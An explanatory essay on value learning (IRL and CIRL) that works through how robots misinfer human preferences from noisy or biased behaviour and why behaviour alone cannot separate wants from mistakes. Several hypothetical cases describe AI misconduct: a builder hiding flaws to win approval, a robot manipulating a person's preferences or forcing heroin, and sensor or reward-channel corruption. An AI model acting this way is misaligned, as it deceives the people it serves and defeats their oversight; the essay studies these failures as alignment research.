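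Both robots applied Bayes' rule correctly to the same ten mornings. The noise model discards whichever choice is rare, whether or not it was the short-sighted one. The robot gets the right answer when she goes to the gym most days, because the rare choices are her lapses. But if she gives in most days, it discards the mornings when she managed to do what she wanted.

The short-sighted error model can be just as wrong about someone else. A woman who likes the sofa and errs at random with β = 1 stays at home 73% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from the 70% for the short-sighted woman who wants exercise. A robot that assumed the first woman was short-sighted would probably conclude that she wants exercise and knock on her door at six.

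β can't represent short-sightedness because the two affect different parts of the choice. β determines how reliably a person picks the action with the highest value, and short-sightedness changes which action seems to have the highest value. Chan and colleagues model it separately, either by lowering the person's discount factor γ or by letting her plan only a few steps ahead. Say that a gym morning costs her 1 in effort and brings 2 in well-being later, so its true value is 1. If she considers only the first step, the gym is worth −1 and the sofa 0. With β = 1 she then chooses the sofa 73% of the time, though the gym is better for her by her own standards. As in Malik and colleagues' method, Q has to be the correct value, so the noise model has no place for this misjudgement. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) makes a similar point, that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational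 person would have to estimate the value of her actions perfectly, which people with limited time and attention can't do.

### Why no positive β repairs the inference

If the robot is too sure of the wrong answer, its designer might try a lower β. With seven sofa mornings and three gym mornings, the odds for comfort are e^(4β), which is about 3,000 to 1 at β = 2 and 1.5 to 1 at β = 0.1. The value that best fits how often she stays at home, β = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85, gives odds of about 30 to 1. The odds approach even as β falls to 0, but no positive β makes them favour exercise.

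A low β delays the error, and a robot that is still unsure may ask her before it cancels the membership. But with enough observations, the robot becomes confident in the error again. At β = 0.1, a hundred mornings with 70 on the sofa bring the odds back to 55 to 1 for comfort. A negative β would reverse the conclusion, but it describes a person who tends to choose what she likes less, so a robot using it would infer that someone who goes to the gym every day dislikes going.

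*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) shows that, in general, assuming Boltzmann rationality leads to the right policies with unlimited data only if the person takes the best actions most often. When that condition fails, the assumption can do worse than learning nothing from the person, as Chan and colleagues found in some simulations.

*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces the constant β with a function β(s), so that the model can treat a person as more reliable in some situations than in others. The robot might use β = 0.1 for choices at six in the morning and β = 1 for those on a Sunday evening. Her ten mornings would then favour comfort by a factor of only e^0.4, and a single class booked on a Sunday evening would favour exercise by a factor of e¹. Together they give odds of about 1.8 to 1 for exercise. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*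 (2026) applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of outputs and a program infers a reward function from their choices. It changes β to give less weight to comparisons that a cognitive bias has probably affected.

Varying β works in the gym example because the Sunday booking outweighs the mornings, and because someone told the robot that her choices are more trustworthy on Sundays. If β is positive everywhere, each morning on the sofa is still at least weak evidence that she values comfort. The robot also can't learn which situations to distrust just from how consistently she acts in them, since she might give in to the sofa very consistently.

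### Errors that repeat

The robot got e⁴ by multiplying ten separate factors, one for each morning. Ramachandran and Amir state the assumption behind this step, which is that the person follows a fixed policy that doesn't change with time or with what happened earlier. Each choice is therefore independent of the others, given her reward function. They also assume that she isn't trying things out to see what they are like.

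Someone in her first month at a gym breaks both assumptions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies people like her, who are still learning how to get what they want. It is natural to assume that such a person's average loss shrinks to zero as she learns. The paper finds that this assumption is generally not enough to recover all her preferences, because she may reveal nothing about how she ranks the options she stops choosing. If she were noisily rational, she would still choose those options occasionally, and the better ones more often, so the robot could learn how she ranks them.

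People who have stopped learning also repeat their mistakes. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of a person who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the shortest, but she takes route A four days in a row. If the robot uses the noise model and already knows that she only wants to get to the office quickly, it still predicts with high confidence that she will take route B on the fifth day. Under that model, once the robot knows the reward function and the current situation, past actions give it no more information about future ones, so the robot must treat the four days as four unrelated mistakes.

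Laidlaw and Dragan move the randomness from single choices to habits. In their *Boltzmann policy distribution*, a person in effect draws a whole policy once, with probability proportional to e raised to the power of β times the policy's expected reward, and keeps to it. The robot learns more about which policy she drew from each action she takes, so after four days on route A it predicts route A again. Real tasks have far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network that takes a few random numbers as an extra input and behaves differently for each setting of them. The robot can then compare her behavior with a varied range of plausible human behavior.

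They tested the idea on records of real people playing *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and deliver soup. In all three kitchens, the standard noise model predicted a player's next move no better than random guessing. The policy distribution predicted almost as well as a model trained on many recordings of other players, though it used only data from the current player, and less than three minutes of it. It also worked better than the noise model for training an artificial partner, but that test used a simulated human.

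The robot was given the reward function in all these tests. A CIRL robot has to infer it, and one that used the noise model would infer from four days on route A that she likes something about that route. Laidlaw and Dragan expect their more accurate model to improve such inferences, but leave that to future work.

The gym example suggests that Laidlaw and Dragan's model would limit the robot's confidence without changing its conclusion. Suppose the woman can have only two habits, going to the gym seven mornings in ten or staying on the sofa seven mornings in ten, and a habit's value is its average reward per morning. If she wants comfort, the sofa habit is worth 0.7 and the gym habit 0.3, and if she wants exercise the values are reversed. With β = 1, the sofa habit is e^0.4 ≈ 1.5 times as probable if she wants comfort as if she wants exercise. However many mornings the robot watches, it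 learns only which habit she has, so the odds for comfort never rise above 1.5 to 1. A higher β would raise that limit, but no positive β would make the sofa habit evidence that she wants exercise. Laidlaw and Dragan say that their model, like ordinary noisy rationality, assumes people are probably close to optimal, and that both may work poorly for someone who is far from it.

### Options that resemble each other

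The formula also treats the available options as independent of each other, so its predictions depend on how finely someone divides them up. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, describe a person who can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, where both paths are equally good. The formula gives the left path a probability of one half. If two more paths are added on the right, almost the same as the original right-hand path, the probability of going left falls to a quarter, even though the left path is as attractive as before. The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection in 1960, and later writers usually explain it with the example that painting half of a city's red buses blue shouldn't make anyone more likely to travel by bus.

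The effect is large enough to change the conclusion about the woman on the sofa. Suppose the robot's designer lists three ways of staying at home, with a book, with a phone and with coffee, and gives all three the same value. With β = 1, a woman who wants exercise then has only a 48% chance of going to the gym, down from 73%, because three poor options attract more random choices than one. The same ten mornings, seven at home and three at the gym, now give odds of about 2 to 1 for exercise instead of 55 to 1 for comfort. If the designer had listed three gym classes and only one sofa, those mornings would give odds of about 6,000 to 1 for comfort.

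Bobu and colleagues correct for this with a similarity-aware model called LESS. It divides the weight of each path by a measure of how many other available paths resemble it, so a cluster of near-duplicates counts as roughly one option. They compared LESS with the standard formula in an online study of 80 participants, excluding three for inattention. One group saw a grid with one good path on each side of an obstacle, and 47.5% went left. The other group saw the same grid with two extra paths on the right. Based on the first group's choices, the standard formula predicts that 23% of the second group will go left, while LESS predicts no change. The actual figure was 41%, much closer to the LESS prediction, but the second group had only 37 people, too few to rule out a modest effect of the extra paths.

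They then asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, for example keeping it away from a laptop. An arm can move in infinitely many ways, so the computer compares each demonstration with a random sample of alternatives. When the robot learned from one person and the sample was small, the standard formula gave noticeably different results for different samples, and LESS was steadier in two of the three tasks. When the robot learned from all 12 people, the standard formula was steadier. Bobu and colleagues could not say which method was more accurate, because nobody knew the participants' true reward functions.

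If LESS counts the three ways of staying at home as one option, the odds for the woman on the sofa return to 55 to 1 for comfort. The standard formula had favoured exercise only because of how the designer listed the options. Accounting better for similar options corrects this without telling the robot anything about short-sightedness.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues study what data a robot needs to discover by itself which options are similar. They replace the independent shocks with correlated ones, so that a person who likes one option more than usual can also like similar options more than usual. They prove that comparisons between two options at a time, the standard data in RLHF, cannot reveal these correlations. Suppose people like the gym, the sofa with a book and the sofa with a phone equally on average. Choices between any two of them then split evenly, whether or not people's liking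 for the two sofa options is correlated. But if people pick the best of all three, the gym gets a third of the choices when tastes are independent and about half when liking for the two sofa options rises and falls together. They prove that best-of-three choices are enough to recover every correlation, and report better predictions of individual preferences on several real datasets.

In their model, people always choose what they like best at the time, so any correlation between choices comes from their tastes. Mistakes with a common cause would look the same in the data. If a warm bed at six makes both the book and the phone harder to put down, the robot will learn that people who like one tend to like the other.

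## Worked cases where the robot learns the wrong thing

In the gym example, the noise model fails because the woman makes the same mistake most mornings. Researchers have constructed other hypothetical cases which show that a robot can go wrong for different reasons, but they don't show how often this would happen.

Three of the cases come from a 22-day colloquium in 2016 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley. MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016) says participants were very interested in CIRL, and that Jan Leike and Tom Everitt led the investigations into its theory. Participants looked for failures in a robot that had a correct model of the world and initially assigned some probability to the best reward function. They accepted that such a robot would learn the right reward function from someone who errs at random or has a slight bias, so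 they tried other kinds of irrationality.

### Circular preferences

Suppose a person choosing between two options at a time picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. People sometimes do this when choosing between risky bets. When all three options are available, she picks A, B and C in the proportions 1 to 2 to 3, so C is her most common choice.

The robot decides which of three options, A, B and C, to offer the human. It considers two hypotheses equally likely. Under both, A is worth 0 to her. Under the first, B is worth 10 and C is worth 5, and under the second those values are reversed. Offering all three options reduces the reward by 1. The robot expects her to take the best option available, so it expects a reward of 10 from offering B and C, 9 from offering all three, and an average of 7.5 from offering A with either of the others. It offers B and C. She takes B, and the robot becomes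 confident in the first hypothesis.

The robot would have learned something else from a different offer. If it uses the noise model with β = 1, her choice of B over C multiplies the odds for the first hypothesis by e⁵ ≈ 148. If it had offered A and B, she would have taken A. That choice is a mistake under both hypotheses, but a worse one under the first, so the odds for the second would have risen by about the same factor. Her preferences are circular, so no reward function fits them. The participants wanted a robot that would stay unsure about her and keep looking for evidence, but this one chose its offer based on expected reward and happened to see only a choice that fitted one of its hypotheses.

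### The puzzle and the hint

In the second case, a person wants to solve a difficult mathematical puzzle but can't do it without a hint. The robot can solve the puzzle, and may even know that she can't. But the solution to a CIRL game assumes that she plays optimally, and an optimal player who wanted the answer would write it down. When she gives up, the robot concludes that she didn't want to solve the puzzle, so it never gives a hint if doing so lowers the reward even slightly.

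Suppose solving the puzzle is worth 10 to her if she wants to solve it and 0 if she doesn't, and the robot thinks these are equally likely. Giving a hint reduces the payoff by 1. A robot that assumes she can solve the puzzle alone values the hint at −1, since it expects no benefit. A robot that knows she needs help values the hint at 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4, and it learns nothing about her wishes if she gives up without a hint.

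A designer could fix this case within the rules of CIRL by specifying in T, the part of the game that determines what happens next, that her attempts fail until she has had a hint. But the designer would have to know in advance what she can't work out for herself.

### The house with hidden flaws

In the third case, a robot builds a house, and a person either approves it or has it torn down. If the robot builds openly, the house is flawless 80% of the time, and she can see any flaws. The robot can also build in a way that always hides flaws. A house she has torn down is worth 0, and an openly built house she approves is worth 10. The robot doesn't know how she feels about being manipulated. If she enjoys it, a house built to hide flaws is worth 11 when she approves it. Otherwise, approving that house is worth −100.

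At even odds that the human enjoys manipulation, building openly is the better choice for a single house by the participants' own numbers, although they took the manipulative house to be the cooperative solution. Building openly is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, while the manipulative house is worth 0.5 × 11 = 5.5, because an optimal player would approve it only if she enjoyed manipulation. The robot would have to be more than 8/11 ≈ 73% sure that she enjoyed it for the manipulative house to be the better choice.

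The failure therefore requires repeated rounds. The robot expects her verdict on one manipulative house to settle which hypothesis is true. The experiment lowers its expected reward on the first house by 8 − 5.5 = 2.5, but if she approves, it gains 11 − 8 = 3 on every later one. Without discounting, the experiment is worthwhile if there are at least three houses to build. For three houses, the expected total is 5.5 + 9.5 + 9.5 = 24.5, compared with 24 for building openly each time.

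A real person can't see the hidden flaws, so she approves the house. The robot concludes that she enjoys manipulation and hides the flaws in all the other houses, counting a gain of 11 each time while she may be losing 100. CIRL doesn't allow for her mistake, because it assumes that both players see the full state of the world, which would include the flaws.

In all three cases, the robot interprets the person's choice as an optimal player's move, even when it could have predicted that she would do something else. If the builder used that prediction when updating its belief, it would know that she approves manipulative houses whether or not she likes manipulation, so it would learn nothing from her approval. The expected value of a manipulative house would then be 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 100 = −44.5, and the builder would build openly.

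People who rate the work of AI systems can also miss flaws. Lang and Forré (2025) propose modelling what evaluators believe about the AI's behaviour and interpreting their ratings accordingly (*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*). A robot builder that did this would treat a person's approval as a judgment of the house she believed she was looking at, which may differ from the actual house.

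A person's beliefs about the robot's abilities also matter. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) gives the example of someone comparing two drives. One is quicker but ends where a poor driver would then go over a cliff. If the robot will drive poorly, she is better off preferring the slower drive. A robot that assumed she was judging by what a perfect driver would do next might infer that she dislikes the quicker route.

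### Misread actions, missing information and long plans

Steinhardt and Evans, in an Alignment Forum post, point out that a robot can also be wrong about what the person did, knew or was working towards. If it thinks she could have done something that was impossible for her, it may infer that she strongly prefers not to do it. The puzzle is a case of this kind. Even recognising an action can involve a judgement about values. When someone attacks a pilot and the pilot hits back by reflex, it is debatable whether the blow reveals anything about what the pilot wants, and labelling it as an ordinary action assumes that it does.

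In *CIRL Wireheading*, Everitt describes a robot that misreads a person's action because of a faulty sensor. The robot has two possible states, which can be pictured as two rooms, the second with a faulty camera. It can move to either room or let the person decide. She prefers the first room. While the robot is there, both of her possible signals have the same effect, so it learns nothing about her preference. In the second room, she gives the signal for leaving, but the camera records the signal for staying. The robot infers that she likes the second room and stays there permanently.

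One commenter thought the example would be better if the person failed to act on her own preferences. Everitt agreed that one could model irrational behaviour in the second room, caused by drugs or propaganda for instance, in much the same way. He preferred the faulty sensor because that example works even if the person is perfectly rational. He thinks it would help somewhat if the robot trusted its estimate for a state only after several sources of evidence agreed. But a group of states with consistent faults could still fool it.

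Missing information can leave several explanations for a person's behavior. If someone takes a drug widely known not to work, he may believe it works, he may have picked up the wrong pill, or he may want the side effects. Each explanation implies a different preference. If someone else keeps forgetting her passwords, a robot that watches her type might infer that she likes resetting them. Standard models of limited information don't capture this kind of forgetting well, because people forget some strings of characters and remember others.

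Steinhardt and Evans also simulated a case of procrastination. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Finishing earlier is slightly better, so a fully rational person would do the work on the first day or never. Alice does it on the last day. One robot allowed only for random errors. After watching her put the work off for six days, it was very confident that finishing was worth less to her than the effort. When she finally did the work, it attributed the whole sequence to heavy noise and returned to roughly its initial belief. The second robot also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, which can cause procrastination and which Steinhardt and Evans knew to include in its error model. It never became confident that she didn't care.

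A robot can mistake a long-term plan for a short-term taste. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A robot that infers she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A robot that infers her goal could be right every time, but if a small error in its model of the plan causes two wrong predictions, it scores worse than the robot that is wrong about what she wants. The first robot's mistake would show only if a shortcut to the goal opened up, because it would expect her to carry on with the boring task.

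Studying how she works more closely might reveal her goal, but Steinhardt and Evans are cautious about relying on this. They point out that language models based on the tree structure of sentences did not outperform simpler ones at predicting the next word, though linguistic theory suggested they would. Incomplete records make the problem worse. A website might record that a student read course notes every evening but have no record that she passed the exam and got an internship.

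The earlier example of the man who smokes while wishing to quit suggests that better prediction would not settle every case. Steinhardt and Evans add a smoker, Bob, who would keep smoking even if a universally effective treatment existed, so the theory that he values smoking also correctly predicts his behavior in hypothetical situations. They still think that an assistant should not offer him cigarettes at random moments. One possible remedy is to learn from the choices people make after careful reflection, but they say that how to turn this into a safe and practical algorithm is an unsolved problem.

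### Whether the robot would manipulate what it learns

The robots in these cases misunderstand people without any incentive to do so. In a 2016 forum discussion, Stuart Armstrong argued that a CIRL robot would also have a reason to manipulate what it learns. If the robot can influence a person's behaviour and assumes she is rational, it can push her into confirming whichever reward function is easiest to satisfy. In one of his examples, a robot forces heroin on someone, who then asks for more, and the robot concludes that the person wanted heroin.

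Christiano replied that no Bayesian robot would do this if it treated the person's preferences as fixed before its own first action. Under Bayes' rule, a robot's current belief equals the average of the beliefs it expects to hold later, so it can't expect any action to push its belief in a chosen direction. A robot that knows it can get someone to say something gives those words little weight, and one that doesn't know this has no reason to try. He said he could not construct a Bayesian agent that behaved as Armstrong described, even with a completely wrong model of the person.

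Another commenter put numbers on the heroin example. The robot thinks there is a 40% chance that the person likes heroin, and that people report their preferences correctly 80% of the time. A dose is worth 5 to someone who likes heroin and −5 to someone who doesn't, so the robot expects a dose to be worth 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1. It also expects to learn just as much by asking without giving a dose, so it doesn't give one. The robot is wrong about addiction, since it thinks there is only a 44% chance that someone who has had a dose will claim to like heroin, but this error gives it no reason to give anyone a dose.

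The result changes if the robot uses one model to predict what people do and a separate one to infer what they want. Suppose the first model correctly predicts that anyone who has had a dose will claim to like heroin, while the second still treats the claim as 80% reliable. The robot can therefore predict that giving the dose will raise its belief that the person likes heroin from 40% to 0.32/0.44 ≈ 73%, at which point heroin's expected reward is about 2.3. If the robot scores its actions by the reward function it will infer afterwards, it gives the dose.

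The commenter suggested that Armstrong had such a robot in mind, and knew of nobody who had proposed building one. Armstrong said that this was not his argument. His robot assumes people are perfectly rational, so it would explain the person's behaviour by a more complicated preference, such as liking heroin only when someone forces it on them. He also said that keeping the average belief constant is not enough for safety, because a robot that makes a person answer a question at random meets that condition too. Christiano agreed that specifying how behaviour depends on preferences is very difficult, but saw this as a separate and more direct objection to IRL.

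His argument also doesn't refute the house case. The robot that builds the first manipulative house expects an even chance that the person will reject it, so the robot isn't trying to steer its own belief. It is wrong about what her approval will mean, and Bayes' rule doesn't prevent that mistake.

Armstrong's later post *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* develops the idea of a more complicated preference. Suppose the helper can talk the woman on the sofa out of exercising. If it does, she will pursue comfort from then on, and otherwise she will pursue exercise. The helper can predict both outcomes but must decide what they show about her preferences. It could treat the persuaded woman as mistaken, but only if it knows which of its own actions are manipulative, and Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour alone can't separate preferences from irrationality.

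The robot could instead attribute one fixed preference to her, "comfort if someone has persuaded me, exercise if not". CIRL excludes this because the reward depends only on the current state and the latest actions. If a designer lets the reward depend on everything that has happened, the robot can treat her as having always had this preference. The robot then meets Christiano's condition, but its first action still determines what she will pursue.

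The helper's choice depends on quantities that her behaviour doesn't reveal. If it can secure a reward of 6 for her when she pursues exercise and 9 when she pursues comfort, it will talk her out of exercising. Doubling the exercise rewards wouldn't change her behaviour in either situation, but the helper could then secure 12 through exercise and would leave her alone. Armstrong considers scaling the two halves of such a preference so that the robot has no reason to favour either, but he doubts that a robot could reliably recognise which preferences have two halves.

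Under Christiano's argument, the woman is therefore protected only if her preferences stay fixed and the robot's hypotheses correctly describe how its own actions affect what she says and does. Armstrong's argument requires a robot that can influence people and finds it plausible that they wanted the result all along. One reader of his post considered these failings minor, because a machine can hardly know what a person wants if she can't work it out herself.

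*Learning meta preferences* suggests having the robot learn from behaviour it can no longer influence, such as the past year's. This would remove the incentive to give anyone heroin, because nothing the robot did now could change the record. It would not help the woman on the sofa, because she stayed home most mornings in the past year.

### Inferring psychology along with the reward

Many of these cases criticize a robot design that few researchers intend to build. In a discussion of *IRL in General Environments*, one researcher complained of repeatedly having to tell people that nobody in the group planned to find "the one true utility function" by just running IRL. Someone else replied that Stuart Russell, one of CIRL's inventors, still gave the impression in articles and interviews that this was the plan.

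CIRL's inventors also knew that a simple version would go wrong with irrational people. In the discussion of Armstrong's charge, a commenter described conversations with Hadfield-Menell about how a workable version might look. The robot would consider hypotheses that each pair a reward function with an account of the person's psychology, and would calculate how probable her actions were under each pair.

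For the woman on the sofa, a simple version would have four hypotheses, since she wants either exercise or comfort and either errs at random or is short-sighted. Suppose the robot starts by considering all four equally likely and uses the same percentages as before. After seven mornings on the sofa and three at the gym, the odds between exercise and comfort are almost exactly even, because a woman who wants comfort and errs at random behaves much like a short-sighted woman who wants exercise. The robot no longer makes the confident mistake it made with the noise model alone, and it has good reason to ask her before it cancels the membership. But watching her for longer would barely help, since after a hundred mornings in the same proportion, the odds would still be only about 1.3 to 1 in favor of exercise.

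## Proofs that behaviour alone cannot separate wants from mistakes

Evidence from other parts of her life might show whether the woman on the sofa wants comfort or is short-sighted. Christiano asks what a robot could conclude if it had all the evidence behaviour can provide. In his *easy goal inference problem*, the robot has unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The robot has to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He calls this the easy problem because the robot doesn't have to gather data or learn to predict anyone. He thinks it is still wide open, even for a person who makes simple decisions in a toy world.

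The table might include the woman turning off the alarm at six and going back to sleep, but nothing in it marks this as a lapse. The robot needs an error model to identify lapses, and Christiano explains why it can't learn one the way machines learn most things, by keeping whichever model predicts the data better. Two error models that reproduce the same table predict the data equally well, even if they classify different actions as mistakes.

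He doubts that a better understanding of the brain would settle the matter. If there is a principled answer to what the brain is optimising, he thinks it is probably something like reproductive success, which is not what a helper needs to know. Cognitive science might also show that the question isn't well defined. He expects a full description of human imperfections to be about as hard to write as a full model of human behaviour.

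Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a model which only summarises past behaviour can predict the effects of some new policies, but can't show whether people would be better off. In Denmark, where taxes on new cars have long been very high, one group of economists inferred what car buyers want from what they buy, and calculated that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on fuel would benefit most citizens. That conclusion relies on the assumption that the buyers choose rationally. If they tend to underestimate what they will spend on fuel, for example, the same purchases could support a different policy.

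### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann state the problem mathematically. The robot knows the person's full policy π and looks for a planner p and a reward function R such that p(R) = π. They call any such pair *compatible* with the policy. R gives each action in each situation a value between −1 and 1. The person always does the same thing in the same situation, though they say this setting can also simulate random behaviour and behaviour that depends on the past.

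Even when people are perfectly rational, IRL can't identify R exactly, but the remaining ambiguity is fairly mild. Doubling every reward or adding 3 to all of them leaves the ranking of outcomes unchanged, so a helper would act the same way. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes a less obvious ambiguity, which remains even if the robot knows exactly how noisy the person's choices are. We can assign any number Φ(s) to each situation s and add Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)] to the reward for each action without changing the person's behaviour. Here E[Φ(s′)] is the average value of Φ in the next situation.

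Suppose γ is 0.9, and Φ is 5 at the gym and 0 everywhere else. The woman now gets an extra 5 for any action she takes at the gym and loses 4.5 for any action that leads there. When she decides whether to go, the 5 is one step away and counts as 4.5, so the two changes cancel. We therefore can't tell from her behaviour whether she dislikes getting to the gym and loves being there, or feels neither. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a robot could resolve this kind of ambiguity by watching someone act optimally in every possible environment.

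If the robot doesn't know how rational the person is, even that isn't enough. Their first theorem states that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns π. The woman's mornings are therefore compatible with a love of exercise, a hatred of it, or any other preference. Observing her in new surroundings doesn't help, because π already includes what she would do in them.

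Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial and connect the result to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be. The woman's behaviour is a fact about how things are, and the robot needs an assumption about her planner to infer what she wants from it.

### How much a cautious helper could lose

A helper that can't tell which reward function is right might still look for a policy that is never too bad. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves a limit on how well this can work for robots whose reward signal may be false. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives the maximum reading. It could bake cakes instead, but for all it knows the reading for cakes is the false one. The limit is that if every reward function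 and every kind of corruption is possible, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the same bound to a robot that learns from behaviour.

The proof pairs each reward function R with its opposite, −R. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could earn under R, and let V be the total that the helper's policy earns. If R is right, the helper's regret is M − V. If −R is right, the best possible total is −m and the helper earns −V, so its regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one is (M − m)/2 or more. For the R with the widest gap between M and m, M − m is the largest regret possible, so the helper's regret under either R or −R is at least half that maximum.

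Suppose the helper arranges the woman's mornings, and either the gym or the sofa is worth 1 to her while the other is worth −1. If it always arranges the gym, its regret could be 2 each morning. If it tosses a coin, she gets 0 on average and the regret is 1 whichever she prefers. No other policy has a better worst case. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) separately proves a similar bound, using the example of a robot that can be in either of two places, only one of which gives reward. The robot's best policy is to alternate between them, which loses half the available reward.

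*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes that a robot consider every reward function that fits the feedback it has received, and choose what does best under the least favourable one. In the gym example, where both preferences fit, this rule leads to the coin toss. It becomes more useful when an assumption has already ruled out some of the reward functions.

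These bounds concern the worst case. Everitt and colleagues don't find their bound surprising, because it allows any relation between the observed reward and the true one, and they take it as a reason to state the assumed relation precisely. A helper that thought the woman nine times as likely to prefer the gym as not could arrange the gym every morning with an expected regret of only 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. But it couldn't get those odds from her behaviour without assuming something about her planner.

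### Five explanations of a nightly slice of cake

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann mainly ask whether we could also use this rule to find the right planner and reward function.

A man who eats a slice of cake every night might love cake and plan well, hate cake and plan perversely, or want nothing and follow his habits. Armstrong and Mindermann show how to construct a planner and a reward function for each case from any policy π. For the cake-lover, the reward function R_π gives 1 to whatever the man would do in each situation and 0 to everything else. A greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so it reproduces his behaviour exactly. For the cake-hater, the reward function is −R_π and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. For the man who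 follows habit, every reward is 0 and the planner returns π whatever the reward function is.

They call these pairs *degenerate* because the pairs only restate the policy. In one such pair, the cake-lover wants everything else he does, even losing his keys, as much as he wants cake.

Most people would probably explain the man differently, perhaps by saying that he likes cake a little, wants much more to lose weight, and plans short-sightedly in the evenings. But this explanation also has an opposite, in which the sign of every reward is reversed and the planner reverses the signs again before planning. The two reversals cancel, so he still eats the cake.

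| What he wants | How he plans | What a helper would do |
|---|---|---|
| To do exactly what he does, including eating cake | Takes what he wants most at that moment | Serve the cake |
| To avoid everything he does | Takes what he wants least at that moment | Take the cake away |
| Nothing | Follows his habits | Anything, since he doesn't care |
| Mainly to lose weight, but also a little cake | Short-sightedly | Keep cake out of the house |
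| Mainly to gain weight, but also to avoid cake | Short-sightedly, after reversing his wants | Feed him something else that is fattening |

### Why a preference for short descriptions does not exclude them

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Suppose, for illustration, that the simplest pair compatible with the man's behaviour takes a program of a million bits. Applying that pair's planner to its reward function gives his policy, so a slightly longer program can output the policy. A few more lines turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs. If these additions total 200 bits, each degenerate pair needs at most 1,000,200 bits, whichever pair is simplest. The opposite of any pair needs only two extra minus signs, so its program is about as long as the original's.

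The proof assumes a "reasonable" programming language, in which short programs can perform basic operations such as reversing a sign or finding the largest of several values. In a contrived language, the sensible explanation could be written as a single 0, while every other pair could need an enormous program. Reasonable languages have no accepted definition.

The proof also doesn't show that Occam's razor would choose a degenerate pair. In the usual formal version of the razor, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's initial probability, so a pair that needs 200 more bits starts out 2²⁰⁰ times less probable. If the sensible explanation were the shortest, a robot could well prefer it to all three degenerate pairs. The robot would have less reason to prefer the sensible explanation to its opposite. If the minus signs add ten bits, the razor can favour one over the other by at most about 1,000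 to 1, and depending on the language it might favour the wrong one.

Armstrong and Mindermann therefore need a further claim, that the sensible explanation is considerably longer than the shortest. They state it as a conjecture and give arguments for it. One is that a sensible explanation needs more detail. Anchoring, for example, is the influence of an irrelevant number on a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible planner and reward function would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail, because by his own standards the cake-lover never makes a mistake and the cake-hater makes the largest possible mistake at every step. They also point out that people disagree about what is rational, and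 that nobody has found a simple way to extract wants from behaviour in several thousand years of trying.

These arguments show that a sensible explanation is complicated, but the man's behaviour is complicated too. If his brain weighs cake against health and gives in when he is tired, the shortest program for his behaviour might carry out the same calculation. The degenerate pairs would then need that program plus a little more, so the sensible explanation would be the shortest.

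The argument might also prove too much, since a similar one would count against using Occam's razor in physics. A physical theory combines laws with starting conditions. Someone could propose that the universe began as an empty void and that its only law is a list of everything that has happened since. That theory is only slightly longer than the shortest program for the same history, yet few people would conclude that simplicity is no guide to the laws of physics.

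The comparison isn't exact, because a physicist can do a lot with a theory that predicts well, while the helper in the easy goal inference problem can already predict everything and still doesn't know what to do. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* describes this difference in purpose. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested treating something as if it had beliefs and desires in order to predict it, whereas a helper attributes preferences to a person in order to satisfy them. The shortest program for a human brain also need not have separate parts for wants and planning. So the conjecture is plausible but unproved, and the claim that Occam's razor would lead a robot to a degenerate pair depends on it.

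Other measures of simplicity don't clearly help. If a robot counts a program's running time as well as its length, the creature of habit still does well, because running him takes no longer than running the policy. The cake-lover looks slower, since a greedy planner has to run the policy once for every available action, but Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that a planner which can read the reward function's code could avoid the repetition. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but a robot could meet that requirement by treating the man as a creature of habit in some situations and as a cake-lover in the others. Rohin Shah, in an introduction to Armstrong's informal version of the argument, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, cautions that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. He finds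 it suggestive, but says it doesn't clearly extend to regularisation, the techniques used in machine learning to discourage needlessly complicated models.

### The assumptions that people share

People often agree when they judge each other's wants and mistakes. The theorems apply to people as much as to robots, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*, which include beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour. Someone who sees the man eat cake and thinks he probably doesn't hate it is using such an assumption.

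In narrow tasks such as driving, a few such assumptions and a simple error model can be enough. Rawat and Rust describe the largest published application of IRL they know of, in which Google Maps inferred people's preferences from 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16–24%. It is fairly safe to assume that most travellers want to arrive, would rather arrive sooner, and are not deliberately choosing routes they dislike.

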